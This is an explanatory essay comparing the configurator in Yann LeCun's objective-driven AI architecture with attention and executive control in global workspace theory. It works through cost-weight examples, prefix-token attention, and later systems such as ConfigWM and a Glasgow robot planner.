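# The configurator in objective-driven AI compared with attention and executive control in global workspace theory

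## What are the configurator and the global workspace?

The configurator is a module that prepares the rest of an autonomous agent for the task at hand. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, set out the agent's design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The agent perceives its surroundings and uses a learned model of the world to predict the outcomes of its possible actions. LeCun calls this kind of agent objective-driven AI because it chooses the actions whose predicted outcomes minimise a cost.

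Global workspace theory is a theory of consciousness that began in psychology with Bernard Baars's *A cognitive theory of consciousness* (1988). In his account, the mind consists mostly of specialised processes that work unconsciously and in parallel. A perception or thought becomes conscious when it enters a small shared store that broadcasts it to all these processes at once. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux later restated the theory in terms of neurons.

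At a high level, the two proposals look alike because each puts a central element among specialised parts and connects it with attention. Whether this similarity matters depends on the details of both.

### A robot, a nut and a screw

LeCun describes his text as a position paper and says that almost all of its ideas have earlier authors. His contribution is to combine them. In one of his examples, a machine joining two parts has to check whether a nut is on a screw. We can extend this example to a robot arm over a bench with a nut, a screw, a few stray washers and a blinking lamp. The agent that drives the arm has six modules.

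Perception uses signals from cameras and touch sensors to estimate the current state of the world, such as where the nut lies and which way the screw points. The world model fills in what the sensors miss, like the thread inside the nut, and predicts the states that different actions would lead to. LeCun calls it the most complex piece of the architecture and thinks designing and training world models may be the main obstacle to progress in AI for decades.

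The cost module takes a present or predicted state and returns a single number called energy, which the agent tries to keep low. Energy is the sum of an intrinsic cost and the output of a trainable critic. The designer sets the intrinsic cost permanently, and it covers things like excessive force on the gripper or a nearly empty battery. The critic estimates future intrinsic cost. It can also score progress towards a subgoal, for example by assigning higher energy to a loose nut than to a seated one.

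The actor proposes sequences of actions and sends commands to the motors. The short-term memory stores past, current and predicted states and their costs. The configurator takes input from all the other modules and adjusts the perception, world model, cost and actor modules for the task at hand.

Once the task is set, the agent plans. LeCun calls this Mode-2, after "System 2", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for slow, deliberate thought. One round of planning goes as follows.

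1. Perception turns the scene into a state, s[0].
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions a[0], a[1] and so on: reach for the nut, grip it, lift it, line it up, turn it.
3. The world model predicts the states that would result, one after another, by the rule s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
4. The cost module scores each predicted state, and the scores add up to a total F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T]).
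5. The actor changes the sequence so as to lower F. Suppose the first plan brings the nut in at a slant, and the world model predicts a jammed thread. F is then high. Because all the modules are differentiable, the actor can compute how F would change with a small change in each action, and it shifts the approach towards the vertical. If the actions are discrete, or F jumps about too much for this to work, a search through alternatives can take its place. Steps 2 to 5 may repeat many times.
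6. The actor sends only the first action, or the first few, to the motors. The states and their costs go into memory, where they later serve to train the critic, and the next round begins with a fresh look at the bench.

Control engineers have long planned this way, and they call it model-predictive control. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, call it the "perception-planning-action cycle" and say the new part is that the agent learns its world model. They also contrast it with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns an action's cost by trying it, whereas here the robot can simulate dropping the nut many times before it moves.

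Planning takes a lot of computation, so the agent also has a Mode-1, in which a policy (a learned mapping from states to actions) produces an action directly. The agent can train such a policy to imitate the results of its own planning, so that a practised task no longer needs planning. Several policies can run at once, but the agent can plan for only one task at a time because it has a single world model "engine".

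The configurator does its work before the six steps begin. In a job with several stages, it would have to do so again whenever the subgoal changes, for instance from gripping the nut to aligning it. How it would find those subgoals is an open problem. LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal, and four months earlier, Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) had listed how to build and train it among the things still to work out. The proposal therefore describes the configurator mainly by its function, with a few suggestions about mechanism.

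### Specialists, a small store and a broadcast

Global workspace theory has much more evidence behind it than the configurator. Baars built the theory by comparing pairs of mental events that are similar except that only one is conscious. A practised reader, for example, turns letters into meanings without noticing how. If the page is upside down, part of that process becomes conscious again, as the reader works out whether a shape is a b or a q and uses the neighbouring letters to decide. Baars concluded from many such cases that the mind contains many fast, automatic, specialised processes. They run without consciousness as long as things go smoothly, and they compete or cooperate for what he calls "central limited capacity". Binocular rivalry is a clear example of this competition. When the two eyes receive incompatible images, one image drives the other out of consciousness instead of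 blending with it.

Baars proposed the workspace to explain how such specialists work together. He compares it to a classroom blackboard and a television station in the passages from his second chapter collected in the University at Buffalo's *Baars (1988) quotes* (2009). A specialist that gains access to the workspace can broadcast its message to every other specialist that can interpret it. *The conscious access hypothesis* (Baars, 2002) traces the idea to the AI tradition of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whose programs combined several specialised sources of knowledge to work on problems that none of them could solve alone. That tradition did not connect the idea empirically with consciousness.

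The basic theory has four parts: specialists that work in parallel, a store with limited capacity, competition to enter it (in which attention plays a large part), and broadcast of whatever gets in. If the robot had such a workspace, a touch specialist might detect that the nut is slipping. Once that message won the competition, the processes for grip, planning and speech would all receive it at the same time, and each could use it in its own way.

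According to the same University at Buffalo extracts, no single system in a true distributed system assigns problems to the specialists or commands them. Different processors can act as the executive for different jobs and pass control to one another. LeCun, by contrast, calls the configurator "the main controller of the agent". The configurator could still correspond to the attention that serves the workspace, but this difference makes it an odd candidate for the workspace itself.

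Dehaene and Changeux, who first published their version of the theory with a colleague in 1998, looked for the workspace in the brain. *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, a 2020 review they wrote with Mashour and Roelfsema, describes it as a network of neurons with long-range connections. These neurons are especially dense in the prefrontal cortex and link the brain's specialised areas in both directions. A content enters the workspace through "ignition", when the workspace neurons that code for it suddenly become active together and keep each other active, while the network inhibits the rest. This explains the workspace's limited capacity, since one ignited content shuts out the others.

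In the review's most telling experiment, van Vugt and colleagues recorded from two visual areas and the prefrontal cortex of monkeys trying to detect a faint stimulus. The monkeys moved their eyes to the stimulus if they had seen it and to a fixed default spot if they hadn't. The same stimulus produced activity in the visual areas whether they saw it or missed it, but it set off strong, sustained activity in the frontal cortex only when they saw it. This ignition also occurred when the monkeys reported a stimulus that wasn't there, so it matches what the animal reports.

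The evidence is less clear on whether ignition also correlates with what the animal experiences. For years, the favourite marker of ignition in human recordings was a late brain wave called the P3b. But the P3b disappears when a stimulus is irrelevant to the task, leaving only an earlier wave, even though people say afterwards that they saw the stimulus. Mashour and colleagues leave open whether people see such stimuli without ignition or whether the stimuli are merely available to be seen.

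### Two senses of "conscious"

That dispute rests on the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) explain it in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, which surveys theories of consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, or what it is like to be in a certain state. Access consciousness is the availability of information across a system for reasoning, verbal report and guiding action. When a driver sees a red light, access consciousness lets her brake, mention the light and remember it later, while phenomenal consciousness is her experience of how the red looks.

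Global workspace theory is a theory of access. Critics say it explains only access and leaves open why a broadcast should feel like anything. Its defenders answer that, in practice, global availability is what people mean by conscious experience. Mashour and colleagues avoid part of this dispute by using "consciousness" to mean conscious access unless they specify otherwise. A rival view, recurrent processing theory, places phenomenal experience in feedback loops within the sensory areas, without requiring a broadcast. Nobody has found a way to produce experience without access in the laboratory, so it is hard to test decisively between the two theories.

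The weaker sense is enough for a comparison with the configurator, because one can look for selection and broadcast in a design without settling what experience is. But even a perfect match would leave open whether the robot feels anything. Chandaria and colleagues call a second difficulty the Specificity Problem. The theories come from research on humans and other mammals, so anyone who asks whether a machine "has a global workspace" is already assuming which features of the human version are essential. Someone who requires ignition will get a different answer from someone who requires only a shared store with a bottleneck.

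LeCun declines to speculate about whether some version of his architecture could have anything like consciousness. He only mentions Dehaene's work, and suggests in passing that the configurator may have to monitor the agent. Two pages later, he speculates about consciousness in people. If the human brain has a single configurable world model, he writes, that might explain why we can carry out only one "conscious" piece of reasoning at a time, and the "illusion" of consciousness might be a side effect of something like a configurator in the brain. He labels this idea highly speculative and gives no argument for extending it to his architecture.

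### Attention and executive control

LeCun assigns the configurator the role of "executive control", which is psychologists' term for setting, holding and switching goals and task rules. Attention, by contrast, determines which content is favoured at the moment. Mashour and colleagues describe attentional signals as selecting a piece of information by amplifying its activity and reducing that of its competitors.

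The Stroop task, a standard laboratory exercise, involves both executive control and attention. A person sees the word "red" in green ink and has to name the ink color. Executive control applies the rule "name the ink, ignore the word", and attention selects the green over the word. The two are closely linked, and Dehaene and Changeux chose this task for their first computer simulation of the workspace. Workspace activity in the simulation rose as the network learned the task, during effortful performance, and after errors, when control is hardest.

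The robot's goal and the content it needs to favour can still vary independently. While the goal remains fastening the nut, the content to favour may change from the nut to the tip of the screw, and then to a washer that has rolled into the way. The goal can also change while the content stays the same. For example, the robot may first have to fasten a nut in plain view and then, on a new instruction, count it.

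LeCun's label for the configurator suggests executive control, but he also lists focusing attention among its effects and compares it to parts of the prefrontal cortex that do both. The first question is therefore whether the configurator does what attention does for a global workspace.

The other question is whether a configurator that sends only settings, and no contents, would do what global workspace theory requires of attention. A *setting*, such as a weight, a gate or an extra input token, changes how a module processes its inputs. A *content* is a representation of something, such as the nut or the goal of fastening it, that other modules can use. A configurator that sends only settings might raise the weight that perception gives to small hexagonal shapes, which would make the nut stand out from the washers. One could say that the configurator indirectly selected the nut, or that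 it only biased perception and any selection happened there.

Global workspace theory is more complicated on this point than its usual summaries suggest. Baars complains in a later preface that many discussions deal with only one of its five proposed conditions for consciousness. His book also gives a large role to what he calls contexts, including goal contexts, which shape conscious experience while remaining unconscious themselves. These contexts may be the theory's closest counterpart to the configurator. No detailed comparison of the two seems to have been published, so answering the question requires checking LeCun's text against the theory's conditions, starting with what the configurator sends to each of the other modules.

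## What does the configurator do to the other modules?

The configurator prepares four of the other modules for a task by changing how they compute. In LeCun's description, it modifies their parameters, attention circuits and connection graphs (which parts of a network pass signals to which), and these changes can route signals or activate sub-networks. The short-term memory sends input to the configurator, as the other modules do, but LeCun does not list it among the modules to configure.

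LeCun says much more about the configurator's outputs than about its inputs. His diagram of the agent leaves out the arrows into the configurator for clarity, and the text doesn't specify what information they carry. Judging by its job, the configurator would presumably need the current state from perception and the current energies from the cost module to move the robot from gripping the nut to aligning it with the screw.

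Early descriptions of the configurator gave few details about how it acts on the other modules. In February 2022, Meta AI wrote that it prepares them "possibly by modulating the parameters of those modules". In April, a slide in LeCun's lecture *A Path Towards Human-Level AI* (2022), headed "Configurator?", listed the module's jobs as executive control, setting subgoals, priming perception, configuring the single world model, and focusing the agent on deliberate ("conscious") tasks. By June, the description no longer included "possibly", and LeCun had concrete suggestions for most of the modules.

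### Perception, the world model and the actor

Only a small part of what the sensors pick up matters for a given task, so the configurator primes perception to extract that part. LeCun compares this to how people prepare to find an item in a cluttered drawer, spot fruit or prey in a forest, read, or count events. He suggests different mechanisms for different tasks.

To detect simple shapes quickly, the configurator could change weights in the early layers of a convolutional network, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter responds to a simple pattern such as an edge or a corner. A robot looking for a nut among washers might strengthen the filters that respond to 120-degree corners, since hexagonal nuts have them and round washers don't. When the task depends on relations between objects, such as joining two parts with screws, LeCun would instead have the configurator modulate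 the inputs to the upper layers of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. In *World Models with Configurable Perception*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) have since built a perception module that is configured by a written task description.

Priming carries a risk that LeCun doesn't discuss. The intrinsic cost, which holds the agent's permanent drives and safety terms, takes its input from perception or from the world model's predictions. If the configurator primes perception so strongly for nuts and screws that the estimated state omits a person's hand, a cost term for hitting people would keep its full weight, but the energy would stay low because the hand is missing from the term's input.

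LeCun imagines the world model as a generic model of the environment, with the configurator modulating a small portion of its parameters for each task. How it does this depends on how far ahead the model predicts. Over a fraction of a second, prediction mostly consists of moving small patches of visual features to neighbouring positions and changing them slightly. When the gripper lifts the nut, the nut's features move with it while the bench's features stay in place. The configurator could adjust such a predictor by opening and closing gates that route features from one position to another.

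Over longer periods, the relevant units are objects and their interactions, and here LeCun prefers a transformer, partly because its function doesn't depend on the order of its inputs and partly because it is easy to configure. He cites robotics work that restricts a transformer's attention to past states so that it predicts causally, and he expects other restrictions to suit it to other tasks.

The configurator may also affect which possible futures the agent considers. The current state doesn't settle everything that will happen, such as whether a dropped nut rolls left or right. LeCun represents this uncertainty with a latent variable, z, and the agent samples values of z to produce different predictions. The probability of each value is proportional to exp(−R(z)), where R is a function called a regulariser. The parameters of R could be constant, predicted by a network from the data at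 hand, or supplied by the configurator. If the configurator's parameters give "rolls left" an R of 0 and "rolls right" an R of 1, the agent will sample left about 73% of the time and right about 27%.

LeCun writes that configuring the regulariser with earlier predictions biases the system towards "good" trajectories. This helps if "good" means likely, because the robot saves computation by ignoring unlikely ways for nuts to roll. But if "good" means convenient for the task, the robot ends up with plans that depend on luck.

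LeCun says least about how the configurator affects the actor. In Mode-1, which involves no planning, the configurator modulates the policy for the task at hand, so the same view of a nut could lead the robot to reach for it in one task and count it in another. In Mode-2, the planning mode, LeCun describes no separate setting for the search over actions, so a new task changes what the actor does by changing the cost it minimizes.

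### How weights on the cost choose a plan

The cost module is the only one for which LeCun writes the configurator's effect as a formula. The intrinsic cost consists of k submodules, IC₁ to IC_k, and the trainable critic of l submodules, TC₁ to TC_l. Each submodule takes a state s and returns an energy, and the module adds these up with weights:

C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + … + u_kIC_k(s) + v₁TC₁(s) + … + v_lTC_l(s)

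The configurator sets the weights u and v. By changing them over time, it can make the agent pursue different subgoals one after another.

A robot compares two plans using two critic terms, one for "nut held" and one for "nut on screw". Each term's energy is low when its condition is met and high when it isn't. Plan A ends with the nut in the gripper and away from the screw, so the terms are 0.1 and 0.9. Plan B ends with the nut on the screw and the gripper open, so the terms are 0.8 and 0.2. For simplicity, this example counts only the final states and sets the intrinsic terms to zero.

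| Weights (nut held, nut on screw) | Cost of plan A | Cost of plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.8 | A |
| (0, 1) | 0.9 | 0.2 | B |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | tie |

The perception module, the world model and both plans are the same in every row, so changing the configurator's two weights is enough to change what the robot does. These weights carry very little information. The weights (0, 1) are the same whether the nut lies to the left of the screw, to the right of it or under a rag. The nut's position is part of the state s, which comes from perception and the world model.

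The robot has to hold the nut before it can fasten it, but a fixed pair of weights can't encode that order. With equal weights, a held nut and a fastened nut tie, as the last row shows, so the robot has no reason to prefer the finished job. The configurator has to supply the order by switching the weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1) at the right moment.

The intrinsic terms need more care. Suppose plan B presses hard enough to raise the excessive-force term to 0.5, while plan A leaves it at 0. With critic weights of (0, 1) and a weight u on force, plan A has a cost of 0.9 and plan B has a cost of 0.2 + 0.5u. At u = 0, force doesn't count. At u = 1, plan B still has the lower cost, at 0.7. At u = 2, its cost rises to 1.2, and the robot prefers to keep holding the nut.

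LeCun insists that the intrinsic cost must be immutable and not subject to learning, because otherwise the agent's behaviour could collapse or drift. But in his formula only the submodules are fixed, while their weights come from the configurator, which would presumably have to learn. He partly addresses this by recommending that the configurator do no more than reweight the submodules, since more complex modulation could make the basic drives hard to control, including any terms that serve as safety guardrails. However, he sets no minimum weight, so the configurator could still turn a submodule off by setting its weight to zero.

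The critic can be more flexible. LeCun suggests training a transformer to measure how far the state of the world is from a condition such as "is the nut set on the screw?", with extra inputs to specify the condition. The designer then wouldn't have to build a separate submodule for every subgoal. LeCun also mentions that an agent could watch an expert, infer the expert's objective and turn it into a critic submodule. The agent could get a "nut on screw" term this way, but it would still need a way to decide when to use that term.

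### Configuration by extra tokens

For the transformers in perception, the world model and the critic, LeCun proposes that the configurator's outputs could be extra input tokens. A transformer represents its input as a set of vectors called tokens. In the bench scene, each token might represent one object. An attention layer derives three further vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of all the tokens, which gives a score for each, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

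weight on token i = exp(score of i) / sum of exp(score of j) over all tokens j

The layer then averages the values with these weights and adds the result to the token that the query came from, so each token takes in information from the others.

Suppose the query from the gripper's token gives the nut and the washer a score of 1 each. If we ignore the gripper's attention to itself, their attention weights are 0.50 each. The configurator then adds a token that encodes the task of fastening the nut. If this token also scores 1, all three weights become one third. If it scores 5 instead, the nut and the washer fall to about 0.02 each. Their weights stay equal because the ratio between them, exp(score of nut − score of washer), doesn't depend on the added token. Within one layer, then, an added token can draw attention away from both objects but can't favour one over the other.

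The next layer can favour the nut, because the gripper's token now contains some of the added token's value. Suppose the key for the nut is (1, 0) and the key for the washer is (0, 1). Without the configurator, the gripper's query in this layer would have been (1, 1), which scores 1 on both. If the added value shifts the query by (2, 0) to (3, 1), the scores become 3 and 1. If we leave out the added token's share, the weights are now 0.88 on the nut and 0.12 on the washer. The nut and washer tokens have also taken in some of the added value, so their keys may have changed.

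The shift towards the nut therefore happens inside the module. The configurator supplies a vector, and the module's trained weights determine how that vector affects later queries. A module that had never learned to use such a vector might ignore it or respond uselessly.

Engineers already steer language models this way. In *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), Li and Liang leave a pretrained model unchanged and train a small set of vectors, the prefix, which influences later activations through the model's existing attention blocks. They report good text generation from training a very small prefix. The configurator's task would be harder because it would have to produce suitable vectors as tasks change and replace them for each new subgoal.

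Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) show in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that added context can't change the relative attention among the content tokens and can only bias an attention layer's output. They also show that prefixes are strictly less expressive than retraining the whole network. These results seem to count against LeCun's claim that extra tokens modulate a transformer's connection graph.

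Experiments on whole language models are more encouraging. *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, a 2025 paper on improving the method, reports that prefixes can change attention patterns significantly, and that longer prefixes change them more because they take a larger share of attention from the input. By the calculation above, prefixes can also change attention patterns by altering the queries of later layers. Both explanations are consistent with the fixed ratio within a single layer. However, the prefixes in these experiments performed badly even though they changed the attention patterns, so redirecting attention is evidently not enough to make a network good at a task.

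A token may not be able to configure a module for every task. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) treats a pretrained network as a predictor that has learned a distribution of tasks, and a prompt as evidence about which of those tasks it now faces. On this view, a prompt narrows down what the network has already learned, and some tasks can't be achieved without changing the weights. A robot whose world model had learned about threaded parts might need only a token to prepare it for a new size of nut, while a snap-fit joint might require changes to the weights.

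LeCun mentions parameter changes and extra tokens close together, but they differ in kind. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, a technical report written with an AI model, classify 382 methods for adapting pretrained networks. They describe most of these as moves from one set of weights to another, whereas prefixes first extend the network itself. A token can also encode something, such as the goal of fastening the nut, which a weight of 0.9 alone doesn't. This difference matters for whether settings amount to selection.

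### One engine, one task

LeCun gives two reasons for having a configurator. The first is hardware reuse. An agent with limited memory for parameters can use the same circuit for many tasks, particularly if it can do them one after another. The second is knowledge sharing. If one world model serves every task, what a robot learns about friction while fastening nuts is available when it opens a jar. Separate models for each skill would each have to learn about friction, which would take more data and computation. LeCun adds that a shared model may let the agent reason by analogy, by applying the model as configured for one situation to a different one.

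The knowledge-sharing argument depends on LeCun's hypothesis that a model trained for an environment needs only minor changes to serve a range of tasks. He calls this reasonable but offers no experiment to support it. The hypothesis is plausible for nuts and jars, but less obviously so for tasks that need different descriptions of the same scene, such as assembling a machine and judging whether a colleague is annoyed.

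Having a single world model limits the agent to planning for one task at a time. While the world model is set up to simulate a nut on a thread, the robot can't also use it to plan a route across the workshop. Practised skills are partly exempt from this limit, but their policies still receive their input from one perception module. LeCun doesn't say how the configurator should prime that module when two policies run at once and need different information.

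LeCun speculates that a brain with room for many independent world models, each fixed for its own purpose, might not need a configurator. The configurator therefore exists to manage a bottleneck on tasks. LeCun's proposed memory for the state of the world has an entry for each entity, such as a bottle or a room, and he sets no small limit on how many entities it can hold at once. A robot with one task could therefore keep track of the nut, the screw, every washer and the blinking lamp.

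### What LeCun leaves open

LeCun considers setting subgoals "perhaps the most important function of the configurator", but he does not explain how the configurator would find them. This open problem is the reason for his phrase "most mysterious", and he leaves the question of how the configurator could learn to find subgoals for future work.

The paper's method for finding subgoals belongs to the actor. In hierarchical planning, the agent has two or more levels of world model and actor. The upper level works with coarse states over long periods. It searches for abstract "actions" that would achieve the overall objective, and these serve as conditions for the level below to meet. If the objective is to fasten a nut, the upper level might infer that the nut should be in the gripper at step 2 and on the thread at step 4. Cost modules then measure how far the lower-level states are from these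 conditions, and the lower level searches for movements that meet the conditions. LeCun notes that the levels could also be optimised jointly, so that a subgoal the arm can't reach would lead to a change in the upper plan.

In this procedure, planning produces the subgoals, and LeCun says only that the configurator may configure the cost modules for the situation. Elsewhere he says the configurator finds the subgoals. The two accounts are consistent if the configurator sets the overall objective and the hierarchy breaks it down, or if the configurator converts the upper level's conditions into settings. He doesn't choose between these readings. Under either one, the configurator would have less to do than the passages about subgoals suggest.

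LeCun describes how to train the world model, the critic and the policy, but not the configurator. Because all the modules are differentiable, one might try to train the configurator like other networks, by adjusting it to lower the agent's cost, but the configurator sets the weights in that cost. With critic weights of (0, 0), plans A and B both score zero, and the robot gets a perfect score by doing nothing. The configurator's choices would have to be judged against a standard it can't change. The long-run intrinsic cost with fixed weights is a natural candidate, since LeCun describes minimising it as the agent's ultimate goal, but he doesn't propose it for this purpose.

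He doesn't say how often the configurator acts, either. He writes that it "pre-configures" the modules for a task, which suggests it acts once at the start, but he also writes that modules are configurable "on the fly". The seven steps he lists for an episode of planning and acting include no step for the configurator. The text allows an update at every step but doesn't require one. If the nut slips from the gripper, a configurator that acts continuously could return to the weights (1, 0) at once, while one that acts only when a subgoal is complete would leave the robot trying to fasten a nut it no longer holds.

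Given these gaps, one could object that "configurator" is just a name for all the interactions between modules that LeCun hasn't worked out. The paper partly answers this objection by giving reasons for having such a module and identifying which modules it affects. It also provides a cost formula that anyone could implement and, for transformers, proposes a mechanism that engineers already use in another setting. These details are specific enough to allow the calculations above.

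The configurator is a function that takes in a task and the outputs of the other modules, and returns filter weights, gates, tokens and the values of u and v, but LeCun doesn't specify its architecture, training objective or schedule. An engineer could build the robot's cost module from his description and do the configurator's job by hand, switching the weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1) when the gripper closes.

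## What has been built or proposed since as a configurator?

Nobody seems to have built the whole configurator, but researchers have built two partial versions and proposed a related controller. ConfigWM, Shen and colleagues' model, adapts its perception to a task that a person describes in words. A small robot at the University of Glasgow has a hand-written "Configurator" that chains simple behaviours into plans. LeCun and two co-authors have proposed System M, a controller for how an agent learns, but it has not yet been built.

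### Perception that depends on a text query

Most world models turn a camera image into the same state whatever the task is, so when several objects move at once, they have to predict all of them, including those that don't matter for the goal. Shen and colleagues cite LeCun's configurator as the idea behind their alternative, in which the task determines what goes into the state.

They first train an encoder, the part that turns images into states. Each training example has a cluttered image, a query such as "red ball", and a clean image that shows the same scene without the other balls. DINOv2, a pretrained vision network, turns the cluttered image into one token for each of its 256 patches and one for the whole image. The query adds at most 32 text tokens. Three transformer layers from a small language model then process these tokens together and predict how DINOv2 would represent the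 clean image.

Training pulls each prediction towards the correct clean image and pushes it away from clean images that belong to other queries. In some examples the cluttered image stays the same while the query changes, so the encoder can't succeed without using the query. This is close to LeCun's proposal that the configurator's outputs could be extra input tokens. Such tokens are useful when the layers that receive them have learned to use them, as they have here.

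The next step is to learn how the world changes. Shen and colleagues freeze the encoder and compress its output into a state S of 192 numbers. Another transformer, F, learns to predict the next state from the current state and an action:

predicted S[t+1] = F(S[t], a[t])

The training loss is the squared prediction error plus a term that stops the model from making every state the same, which would make prediction trivial. F works with what the encoder has put into the state and never receives the query.

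To plan, ConfigWM needs an image of the present scene, an image of the goal and a query. The encoder applies the same query to both images. The planner then uses the cross-entropy method. It draws many random action sequences, uses F to predict the final state of each, and scores each by the squared distance between that state and the goal state. It keeps the best sequences, draws new ones that resemble them, and repeats. The agent carries out the first part of the best sequence found, then plans again from a new image.

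Only perception receives the query, but the query affects the rest of the system too. If the query is "red ball", a low score means that the red ball is near its place in the goal image. Changing the query to "blue ball" makes the planner try to move the blue ball instead, though the formula for the score stays the same. LeCun's design would use separate settings for perception and cost, whereas ConfigWM uses the query to change both. This is simpler, but it leaves no way to look for one thing while pursuing another. For example, a robot that has to fasten a nut without touching a hot pipe needs to perceive the pipe, even though it isn't part of the goal.

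### How well the query works

Shen and colleagues tested ConfigWM in three simulated environments. In Two-Room, a ball has to travel through two connected rooms to a target. In Push-T, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block into a given position. In OGBench-Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. Each environment comes in nine versions, with zero to eight moving distractors that look like the target apart from their colour. The distractors follow paths taken from other recorded runs. For the robot arm, each distractor is an extra scene, so the hardest version shows a grid of nine arms, and the query identifies the target by colour.

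The five models compared with ConfigWM have no query. Four of them, LeWM, Sub-JEPA, TC-LeWM and EB-JEPA, learn their encoders from scratch, and EB-JEPA was tested only in Two-Room. LeCun co-authored the LeWM and EB-JEPA papers, so even he has recently worked on world models that plan without a configurator. The fifth model, DINOv2-WM, is a control that has the same dynamics model and planner as ConfigWM but uses DINOv2's ordinary output.

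The table gives success rates in percent. Each dynamics model was trained and tested with the same number of distractors. Each row shows the rival with the best average in that environment.

| Environment | Random actions | ConfigWM, 0 distractors | ConfigWM, 8 distractors | Best rival, 0 distractors | Best rival, 8 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 30.0 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 98.0 (DINOv2-WM) | 52.7 |
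| Push-T | 4.0 | 49.3 | 36.0 | 81.3 (LeWM) | 6.0 |
| OGBench-Cube | 53.3 | 83.3 | 68.0 | 81.3 (DINOv2-WM) | 53.3 |

ConfigWM beats the strongest rival by an average of 22.3%. The detailed results imply that this figure is in percentage points and includes a second set of tests, in which the dynamics models were trained only on clean scenes. With eight distractors, ConfigWM keeps an average of 83.8% of its clean-scene success, compared with 42.0% for the rivals.

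Those last two percentages can mislead, because random actions already succeed 53.3% of the time in OGBench-Cube. ConfigWM appears to keep about four fifths of its success there, but its lead over random actions falls by about half, from 30.0 points to 14.7. The competing models are at or near chance there with just one distractor, yet a model at chance still counts as having kept well over half of its success. The evidence is much clearer in Two-Room, where ConfigWM barely declines.

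On Push-T, LeWM succeeds far more often than ConfigWM in clean scenes, at 81.3% against 49.3%. Most of that gap probably comes from the pretrained vision network, since DINOv2-WM reaches only 58.7%. With a single distractor, however, LeWM succeeds only 22.0% of the time if it was trained on clean scenes and 4.0% if it was trained on scenes with one distractor, so training with distractors doesn't by itself teach a model to ignore them.

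Two further tests measured the states directly. The first used a simple linear formula to estimate physical quantities, such as the target's position, from the state. As the number of distractors rose from zero to eight, the correlation between estimated and true values fell by 0.005 for ConfigWM and by 0.497 for the rivals. Averaged over the tests, ConfigWM's correlation was 0.365 higher. The second test involved matching the state of a cluttered scene with its clean counterpart among 400 candidates. ConfigWM's reported gain in first-choice accuracy was 75.5%.

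The best evidence that the query matters comes from giving ConfigWM the wrong one. Shen and colleagues kept the scene, the model and the planner the same, but named a different object in the query. Average success across the three environments fell from 67.8% to 31.6%, which is close to the 29.1% that random actions achieve. Presumably the planner was trying to move an object that didn't respond to its actions.

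This test doesn't show that perception is the best place to use the query. The rival models had no input indicating which object mattered, and they weren't trained to remove distractors as ConfigWM's encoder was. Even when ConfigWM's dynamics model trained only on clean scenes, its encoder had already trained on cluttered ones. A fairer comparison would give a rival model the same colour name somewhere else, for example as an input to the dynamics model.

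### What ConfigWM leaves to the experimenter

A person chooses the query, and it stays the same for the whole attempt, which limits how far perception can adapt as the agent's situation changes. In the planning tests, the queries differ only in colour. Shen and colleagues say their method isn't restricted to colour, but they don't test whether one agent can be configured to fasten a nut and then to count nuts, as LeCun's agent would have to be.

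The tests also can't show the danger of priming perception too strongly. The distractors are painted onto the images and don't exist in the simulation, so the agent can't bump into them, and an encoder that removes everything outside the query does no harm. On a real bench, the agent could hit something the encoder had removed, such as a person's hand.

Shen and colleagues trained versions of the encoder on real images from household, robot and instructional videos, to which an image-editing model had added irrelevant objects. The queries were ordinary task descriptions. They then trained simple classifiers to find the added objects from the encoder's output. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the classifiers' average precision fell from about 0.55 with the ordinary vision networks to 0.37 with the configurable encoder. For regions that mattered to the task, it stayed at about 0.60. The added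 objects were therefore harder to detect but still detectable, which may be what a safe robot needs. But the study had only 60 test cases and no planning, so it provides little evidence of how a robot would behave.

ConfigWM also provides a small test of LeCun's argument for sharing one module among many tasks. A single encoder trained on all three environments did as well as the separate encoders in Two-Room and slightly better in Push-T, but about ten points worse in OGBench-Cube. Each environment still had its own dynamics model, so the experiment did not test LeCun's more ambitious hypothesis that one world model needs only minor changes to serve many tasks.

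### A robot that chooses its next behaviour

Unlike ConfigWM, the Glasgow robot can change its goal along the way. Lafratta, Porr and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-loop Multi-step Planning*, built it from temporary controllers called Tasks. A Task responds to one thing, such as an obstacle, and ends when that thing no longer needs a response. The four kinds of Task are driving straight towards or past something, driving straight by default, turning left and turning right. They cite LeCun's paper for the name of the Configurator, which creates the Tasks and sets their order.

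Suppose the robot is heading for a target one metre away and an obstacle blocks its path. It plans as follows.

1. The Configurator simulates the current drive in Box2D, a physics engine made for games. It builds the simulated obstacles from the readings of a laser scanner. The simulated robot hits the obstacle.
2. It simulates alternatives, such as turning left and then driving straight, or turning right and then driving straight.
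3. It stores each simulated Task in a map, together with what the Task was responding to and whether it ended in a collision.
4. It continues from the most promising entry in the map. Entries cost more if they end far from the target or close to an obstacle, and a collision adds a penalty.
5. It picks the chain of Tasks that leads to the cheapest entry and sends the corresponding commands to the motors.

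The Configurator also changes what the robot takes into account. It keeps only the scanner points in a strip ahead of the robot when it simulates driving, and only those in a 39-centimetre square when it simulates turning. A hand-written rule supplies the intermediate goals. While the robot goes round an obstacle, it responds to the obstacle instead of the target. In the most complete version, an "attention window" the size of the gap between robot and target moves along with the robot. Once the obstacle is outside this window, the robot responds to the target again.

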